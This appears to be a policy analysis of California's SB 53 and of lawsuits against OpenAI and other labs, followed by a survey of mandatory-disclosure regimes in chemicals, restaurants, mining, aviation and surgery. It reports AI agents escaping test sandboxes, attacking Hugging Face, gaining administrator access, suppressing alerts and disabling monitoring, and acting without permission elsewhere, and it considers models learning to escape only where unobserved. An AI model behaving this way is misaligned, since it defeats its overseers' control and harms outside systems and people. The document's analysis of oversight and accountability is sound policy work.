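SB 53 makes promises binding by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbidding them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The company in the May case left its sandbox logs unread until Monday, so it would violate the ban if it later announced that it always reads its logs within 12 hours.

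California's Unfair Competition Law, which is much older and covers every industry, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The attorney general can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone relied on it or lost money. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state can also treat a violation of another statute, potentially including SB 53, as unfair competition. The law also covers statements made outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit over press releases and letters in which Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. A company's blog post about how carefully it tests its models could probably support a similar suit.

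A company can also make a promise directly to the state. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, OpenAI signed a memorandum with Bonta in October 2025 that let it restructure its business while its nonprofit kept control. Not For Private Gain (2026), which also opposed the restructuring, writes that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board "supposedly" has the power to halt the release of a model. On paper, that power is a stronger control than anything in SB 53. But OpenAI's own directors exercise it, and nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board.

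### The Midas Project's complaints

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early 2026. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had omitted safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It said its tests and an internal advisory group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

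OpenAI's reply shows that the difficulty of measuring a model's abilities affects promises as well as bans. If a safeguard applies only to models with an ability that nobody can measure well, the developer in effect decides whether its own promise applies.

The second complaint, in September, relied on a more specific text, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing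 a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI did publish other assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, under an older policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest rating, but according to the Midas Project the framework contains no assessment of loss of control. The missing assessment was the one most relevant to the July break-in, which involved a version of GPT-5.6.

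OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This suggests that OpenAI sees the newer framework as a description of work it already does. But the Preparedness Framework apparently does not cover loss of control, which OpenAI lists among the risks the newer framework covers.

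OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them. It could then have kept its promise to assess the models but violated a different part of SB 53, which requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. OpenAI could answer that its published evaluations were an adequate summary, but they would have left out one of the four categories.

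The four categories are the ones the EU code of practice makes compulsory, and the framework uses both the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's "critical safety incident". OpenAI evidently wrote one document for both jurisdictions. A commitment made under a voluntary European code could therefore lead to a penalty in California, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework regardless of why it made each promise.

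Neither complaint had led to a penalty by early December 2026. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

### Whether vague promises pay

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The two complaints support the worry that SB 53 rewards companies for using that freedom to write vague frameworks. In February OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to unclear wording, but that defense was much weaker in September because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier.

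The EU code's measurable tiers and New York's demand for detail discourage companies from writing vague frameworks. A court could also interpret an ambiguous framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but it might hesitate when the result is a penalty.

Consumer law treats vagueness differently because liability depends on the impression a statement leaves. Courts usually excuse praise too general for anyone to rely on, such as "we take safety seriously". They are less likely to excuse a specific claim such as "our engineers supervise every test" if some tests ran unsupervised. A company with weak safety practices runs the least legal risk under both laws by describing them accurately, which informs the public but does not by itself make anyone safer.

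### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Seven weeks later, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53.

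A prosecutor has good reasons to prefer the older laws. According to the state, SB 53 did not require a report of the break-in, and it caps each penalty at $1 million. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication separately, so 400 of them would reach the same amount. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A violation of SB 53 could still serve as the "unlawful" practice under that law, particularly since Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He would have to show that the policies OpenAI broke were part of its published framework.

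The unfair-competition claim depends heavily on a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. The table summarizes the state's allegations.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges happened |
|---|---|
| Experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
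| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to prevent a breakout | Hundreds of agents reached the internet, and agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems |
| It kept appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removed the safeguards in its products from models under test |

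The allegation about monitoring looks strongest, because OpenAI itself says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The last allegation is weaker by itself, because testers often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, as the EU code recognizes. The state would do better to argue that OpenAI removed them without a sandbox strong enough to make up for their absence.

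Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July KQED had asked how often this happened at companies that chose not to mention it, and this is the first substantial answer for any company. The figure is hard to interpret because the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, sort the cases by severity, or give the total number of tests. Under the wide definition, the 80 cases could include many in which an agent briefly went somewhere it should not have. Bonta treated them as comparable when he told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

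California says it still lacks the details. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the investigation. If the accusation is true, California still had no full list of incidents four months after the break-in, despite its subpoenas.

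### The claim of public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. A factory's pollution of a town's river is a typical example. A public nuisance claim suits a government that wants to prevent further harm, because a court can order the defendant to end the nuisance.

Bonta argues that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer or internet connection. That would affect a considerable number of people, but most of them have not yet been harmed. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous for use inside homes. The paint in that case was already on the walls, whereas Bonta has to persuade a judge that the risk of another escape is itself a substantial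 interference.

Other courts have resisted broad uses of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought legislators should make such policy. Bonta's claim avoids one weakness of that case. OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face, rather than selling a product that somebody else misused, and in that respect it is more like a polluting factory than Johnson & Johnson was.

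Florida had combined claims of deception and public nuisance in a June suit against OpenAI, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. That suit also alleges negligence and strict liability. It concerns people who died or became violent after using ChatGPT, so Florida can point to victims, which California mostly cannot do.

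### What California wants from OpenAI

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint's caption also lists civil penalties, which punish the company. Barmann reported that the state was seeking monetary damages, but those compensate victims.

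An order to change practices could matter more than the money. A judge might require OpenAI to keep test environments off the internet, have someone watch every test, or stop a test when agents behave suspiciously. OpenAI would then have something like the risk-management duty that SB 53 lacks, but the order would not bind its competitors.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. This does not rebut the deception claim, since a company is not entitled to mislead people just because its competitors have the same flaws. It is a stronger argument against the nuisance claim, where a court has to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. It is also a fair argument for an industry-wide rule.

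Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. But Bonta used some of the company's later disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October announcement that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Prosecutors could hardly ignore such evidence, but other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. GovAI's proposed safe harbors are meant to address this problem.

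### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to go much further. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It says "Defendants must be stopped", and Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. Their only claim is under the Unfair Competition Law.

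The nonprofits rely on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. They also describe recent incidents, including agents that entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

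The evidence is uneven. Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers many bad outcomes, not only extinction, and Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world dates from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. The incidents are more recent, but in one of them an agent got around a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia. The incidents show that agents act without permission, which is a more direct argument for better containment than for halting development.

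This use of warnings also gives executives a reason to play down the danger, so that plaintiffs have less to quote. Securities law limits this incentive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had to tell investors about material risks even if those warnings might later appear in a lawsuit.

The nonprofits may struggle to reach trial. A 2004 ballot measure requires private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law to show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association meet this test by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could try the same argument. The requirement does not apply to Bonta because he is the attorney general.

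### Can a court write a ban that legislators left out?

California law does not rule out a judge using a general consumer law to ban the deployment of AI models. That would be a strange result, since Newsom vetoed a narrower deployment ban in 2024 and New York repealed one in 2026. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the Legislature has clearly permitted, but added that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. The veto of SB 1047 left the law unchanged, and SB 53 contains no provision allowing developers to release any model they have written a report about.

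The companies can reply that the Legislature considered these risks closely and chose disclosure. That argument carries some weight because the Legislature is elected, but the Legislature also wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly so that courts could deal with practices it had not foreseen.

The larger obstacle is practical. A judge can find out whether OpenAI monitored its tests and order it to monitor them in future. To halt frontier development, the judge would have to decide which models count as frontier, how companies could show that it was safe to resume, and what to do about competitors outside the case. California courts may decline to issue orders that would require them to set complex economic policy or act as a regulator. OpenAI made a related argument in an earlier case, calling AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American's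 *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

The climate case *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) is a partial comparison. The US Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to limit power plant emissions, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress has given no agency the same authority over frontier models, so that reason would not apply to them. The Court also doubted that judges had the expertise to set such limits, and that doubt applies at least as strongly to AI.

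Bonta therefore has a reasonable chance of getting specific duties imposed on one company. The nonprofits are much less likely to win a ban, though a judge who accepted part of their case might order better monitoring or containment at all five companies.

### Outside auditors

Most broken promises are visible only from inside the company. An outsider can see that a system card lacks a risk tier, but not whether an engineer read the logs. This matters because, according to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

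The two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 on verification organizations and AB 1405 on the register of auditors, regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire them. The laws may still help if another law creates demand for audits, but Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028, a year before the register has to exist.

The federal government has asked for auditors sooner. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The commitment is voluntary, and missing the deadline would not by itself break any statute. But if a company told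 customers it had an independent auditor when it did not, Bonta could use the same law he has used against OpenAI.

Finding skilled auditors and reliable methods may be harder than arranging contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework depends on measures of loss of control and on certified assessors that "do not yet exist", and predicts that the work will take years. This is a serious problem for auditors who have to judge whether a model is safe. Auditors could start checking now whether a company kept a specific promise, because comparing a log's timestamp with a 12-hour deadline requires no new methods, though they would have little to compare if the promise were vague.

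### Free-speech limits on disclosure

The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial statements, so laws against deception are fairly secure from constitutional challenge, more so than laws that force a company to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may usually require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts review requirements to give opinions much more strictly.

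A federal appeals court has already ruled against California on this point. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because it thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the same year, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Although the assessments went to officials and not to the public, the court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harm.

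By this reasoning, a law can safely require a company to report the date of an incident, because the date is a fact. A requirement to publish an estimate of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, since experts disagree widely about that risk. SB 53 has a good defense because companies describe their practices in their own words and decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. That freedom also lets them write vague frameworks. If legislators respond by requiring companies to publish a probability of losing control, or to describe their models in terms the state has chosen, the law will become more useful but also easier to challenge.

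## Whether mandatory disclosure has changed conduct in other industries

Disclosure laws for AI rest on the idea that companies behave more safely when they must reveal what they do. California's law is too new to test this, but American governments have long required disclosure about toxic chemicals, restaurant kitchens, mines and heart surgery, and researchers have measured the effects. Some of these rules improved conduct, though often by less than their supporters first thought, and at least one seems to have harmed patients.

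### How a published fact could make a company safer

Suppose the company in the May case had to publish how often its models left a sandbox. The obvious effect would be outside pressure. A bank that uses the models might switch to a competitor, investors might sell their shares, an engineer might turn down a job there, and an insurer might raise its premiums. All of this would cost the company money, so it would have a reason to repair the sandbox before publishing the number.

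A regulator could also notice that models at three companies had escaped through the same flaw, and warn other companies. The company itself might learn from having to count the escapes, because its managers may never have seen the total. Finally, a published promise can become enforceable, as California's suit against OpenAI is meant to show. Enforcement depends on courts, however, and the research from other industries deals mostly with outside pressure and learning.

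### Toxic chemicals

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes American factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by 43 percent in the first eleven years, although the inventory did not require any factory to release less.

Investors reacted to the figures. *Pollution as News* (1995) found that on the day the first figures came out, in 1989, the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value beyond what market movements would explain. Journalists were more likely to write about the companies with the highest numbers. Some managers acted before the release. Monsanto's chief executive pledged in 1988 to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent.

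It is much harder to show that disclosure caused the 43 percent fall. Factories across the country began reporting at the same time, which left no obvious comparison group, and governments were tightening other pollution rules in the same years. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* tried to separate the effect of disclosure from that of the other rules by linking petroleum refineries' reports to census data on each plant and comparing states. It concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effect and underestimated the benefits of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Where disclosure did help, the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the data. If so, the most famous success of disclosure depended on officials who had the power to act on the data.

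The inventory also measures releases in pounds, which are a poor guide to danger. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states distributed the data to the public, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed. A factory can lower its total by eliminating a large quantity of a fairly mild chemical while still releasing a small quantity of a very toxic one.

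More recent evidence is more favorable to disclosure. Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of facilities on either side of state borders and found that toxic emissions fell when a state enacted or strengthened its freedom-of-information law. The effect was concentrated in states with lenient environmental policies, where other pressure on polluters was presumably weak. California has given up this advantage for AI by exempting incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law.

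### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited these kitchens for years, but the new cards showed diners the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the grade cards were introduced. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Better scores had not increased a restaurant's revenue before the cards, but afterward an A brought in about 5 percent more than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California and to other digestive disorders. The hospital figure mattered most because inspectors had apparently become more generous, with a suspicious number of restaurants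 scoring exactly 90, the minimum for an A.

Officials and commentators later cited the fall in illness in most of the debates about restaurant grading that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader could find for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The three researchers then tested whether grading had caused the fall, using 26 years of hospital data instead of the original five. The longer record showed that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the original data began, so illness was already falling when the grade cards appeared. When the researchers applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect" there. The benefit disappeared once they accounted for the outbreak.

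In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have made food safer there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought such an effect implausible across ten counties, especially because much of the outbreak seemed to come from a single egg ranch. Handan-Nader and Ho's argument is stronger, because the decline began about three years before the first card was issued.

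Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did react to the grades, but that does not show that fewer of them fell ill. Some later evidence from New York City suggests that fewer did. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections there fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. But an outbreak that hit the city and the rest of the state differently could distort that comparison too.

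### Mine safety

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Inspectors had issued the mine more than 600 safety citations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet (2016). Congress responded by requiring mining companies listed on the stock market to include their safety records in their financial reports and to make a special filing whenever an inspector finds an imminent danger.

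Dodd-Frank's mine safety disclosure rule allowed an unusually good test. The government's mine safety agency already published the same records on its website, so the rule changed only where investors would see them, and it did not apply to privately owned mines. Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared privately owned mines with those of listed companies. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the listed companies' mines. Productivity fell by 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies made real, slightly costly changes. Investors seem to have prompted these changes, since the median share price reaction to a safety notice was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company also had to file it with the financial regulator.

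Christensen is wary of using these results to argue for more disclosure. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022), he warned that listed companies may leave the most dangerous mines to private or foreign owners, who may be no more careful. The 13 percent figure would then overstate the benefit to the country's miners. He also thought that lawmakers had turned to disclosure on climate change and conflict minerals because it was "just the approach with the least political resistance". California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 looks rather similar.

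The mining rule also added publicity to a system that was already strict. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, the operator must withdraw the miners whether or not investors learn of it. The study therefore measures what publicity adds to inspection, and provides little evidence of how well publicity would work alone.

### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

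The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Few pilots wanted to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics write to NASA in confidence. NASA removes the names, publishes the reports in a database and sends alerts about hazards. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. The system typically receives around 100,000 reports a year.

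The whole benefit of this kind of disclosure comes from learning. Unlike a restaurant grade, it isn't meant to shame anyone or drive away customers. It is the model for proposals, such as GovAI's, to protect AI companies that report their near misses.

But the evidence that the reporting system works consists mainly of examples. Fatal accidents on American airlines have become far rarer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, training and aircraft have all improved over the same period, and no study has convincingly isolated the contribution of the reports. An increase in the number of reports could mean either that flying has become more dangerous or that people are reporting more honestly. Common sense still strongly supports the system, because a warning about that mountain would have taken very little effort and might have saved 92 lives.

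### When disclosure backfires

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's death rates for heart bypass surgery. The rates were adjusted for how sick the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the data didn't include, so they could improve their published records by operating on healthier people. In one survey, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said they had become more selective about which patients they operated on.

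*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) measured how report cards affected elderly heart attack patients. It followed patients whether or not they had surgery, so that hospitals' choices about whom to operate on would not skew the results. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania performed more bypass operations, and all of the increase went to healthier patients, who gained no clear benefit. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to the hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Sicker patients became more likely to reach a teaching hospital, but the researchers thought the report cards had done harm on balance, at least in the first few years.

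This case is alarming because the published figures improved. The death rate among patients who had the operation fell by about one percentage point. An AI developer could create the same illusion by running fewer or easier escape tests, which would reduce the number of escapes it reported without making its models any less dangerous.

Companies can also move the risk to where they do not have to report it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* found that American power plants cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent once they had to publish them. But where owners also had smaller plants that were exempt from reporting, emission rates at those plants rose by 25 to 60 percent, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. Frontier developers can similarly do risky work with models below the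 computing threshold, or keep a model for internal use, for which California requires no public report.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider go much further, calling mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that people face far too many disclosures to read, don't understand most of what they do read, and rarely make better decisions as a result. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and offends hardly anyone. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated the Los Angeles grades as a rare success before the reanalysis by Ho and colleagues.

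Their critique is persuasive about mortgage forms and privacy policies. It is weaker against laws like SB 53, because they do not depend on ordinary customers reading a frontier AI framework. A single nonprofit can compare a framework with a system card and start a complaint, as The Midas Project has done. But specialist readers still need some way to make the company change.

### Which conditions hold for loss of control

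The more successful rules shared several advantages. A handful of cases cannot prove that all of these advantages are necessary, but the comparison with AI is not encouraging.

| Subject | What the disclosure measures | Who can act on it | How often events recur | What else the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Pounds released | Investors, neighbors, state officials | Every year | Limit many pollutants |
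| Restaurants | Inspection score | Diners | About two inspections a year | Close the kitchen |
| Mines | Citations and injuries | Investors | Constantly | Withdraw the miners |
| Aviation | No reliable rate | Airlines and the FAA | About 100,000 reports a year | Ground aircraft and suspend pilots |
| Loss of control, under SB 53 | No standard measure | Customers, but only for released models | Many near misses, no catastrophe so far | Seek penalties for breaking the disclosure law |

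Measurement is the easiest of these to improve. A company could count unauthorized connections from its test environments, or the hours that pass before someone reads a log. SB 53 lets each company describe its practices in its own words, so customers cannot compare developers the way diners compare restaurant grades. In Los Angeles, restaurants improved their scores almost as much in cities where displaying the grade card was optional as where it was mandatory, which may mean that a standard format matters more than compulsion. However, Jin and Leslie caution that the restaurants in the optional cities may have expected display to become mandatory soon. Any standard count would need a denominator, which OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control lacks, and some protection against the kind of gaming surgeons used.

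Even a good count of serious escapes might not show whether a law was working. Ho and colleagues began their reanalysis after planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They had realized that cases of foodborne illness varied too much for the trial to reliably detect even a 20 percent fall. Serious escapes are much rarer than food poisoning. If an industry averages ten a year, the count will fall outside the range of 7 to 13 about one year in four by chance alone. If a law reduced the average to eight, it could take a long time to detect the change.

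A deeper problem is that few people have a personal reason to act on what an AI developer discloses about loss of control. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C grade protects his own health. A bank that leaves a careless AI developer gains much less, since a model that escaped permanently could harm everyone, including the customers of more careful companies. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Toffel, 2012) raised the same doubt about greenhouse gases, which worry a factory's neighbors less than toxic chemicals do. The 7 percent fall at power plants suggests that disclosure can still work in such cases, because some investors and campaigners care about global harms. But they are unlikely to know about the risks from a model that a company uses only internally, and such a model has no customers who could leave.

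Investors, employees and insurers might fill part of this gap. The mining study shows that shareholders can respond to danger, but a mine accident clearly costs the owner money, whereas some investors might see a sandbox escape as a sign of an impressive model. Insurers could require inspections before covering a developer, but they have no history of catastrophic losses on which to base premiums. Employees probably have the most leverage, because they know what happens inside the company and are hard to replace. Their influence depends on whether they can speak up safely, and New York's law does not protect employees who speak up.

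The argument for disclosure depends on learning from repeated events. Near misses are common, and many have ordinary causes such as a weak sandbox or an unread log. A larger disaster could easily have the same causes, so collecting reports of near misses would be useful, as the United crew's report could have been. Unfortunately, SB 53 leaves most of them out.

The analogy with aviation fails for a model that conceals what it is doing. The mountain in Virginia was the same for both flights, but engineers who discover an escape will retrain the model. Retraining may remove the tendency to escape, or only the tendency to escape where people can see it. In the second case, the incident record would improve as the danger grew, much like the surgeons' death rates. If the first unmistakable failure were irreversible, it would be too late to apply the lesson. Earlier reports could still help, but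 only if somebody was willing to act on ambiguous signs.

That makes the regulator's other powers especially important, and the laws differ most in those powers. The EU's AI Office can examine a model and have it restricted, so its powers are roughly like a mine inspector's, at least after release. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report and pass it on. Cordis and colleagues found that public access to information had the largest effect where state policy was lenient, which gives some reason for hope in California. But even in the most lenient state, factories were subject to federal pollution limits, and no federal statute sets a comparable limit on what an AI developer may do with an unreleased model.
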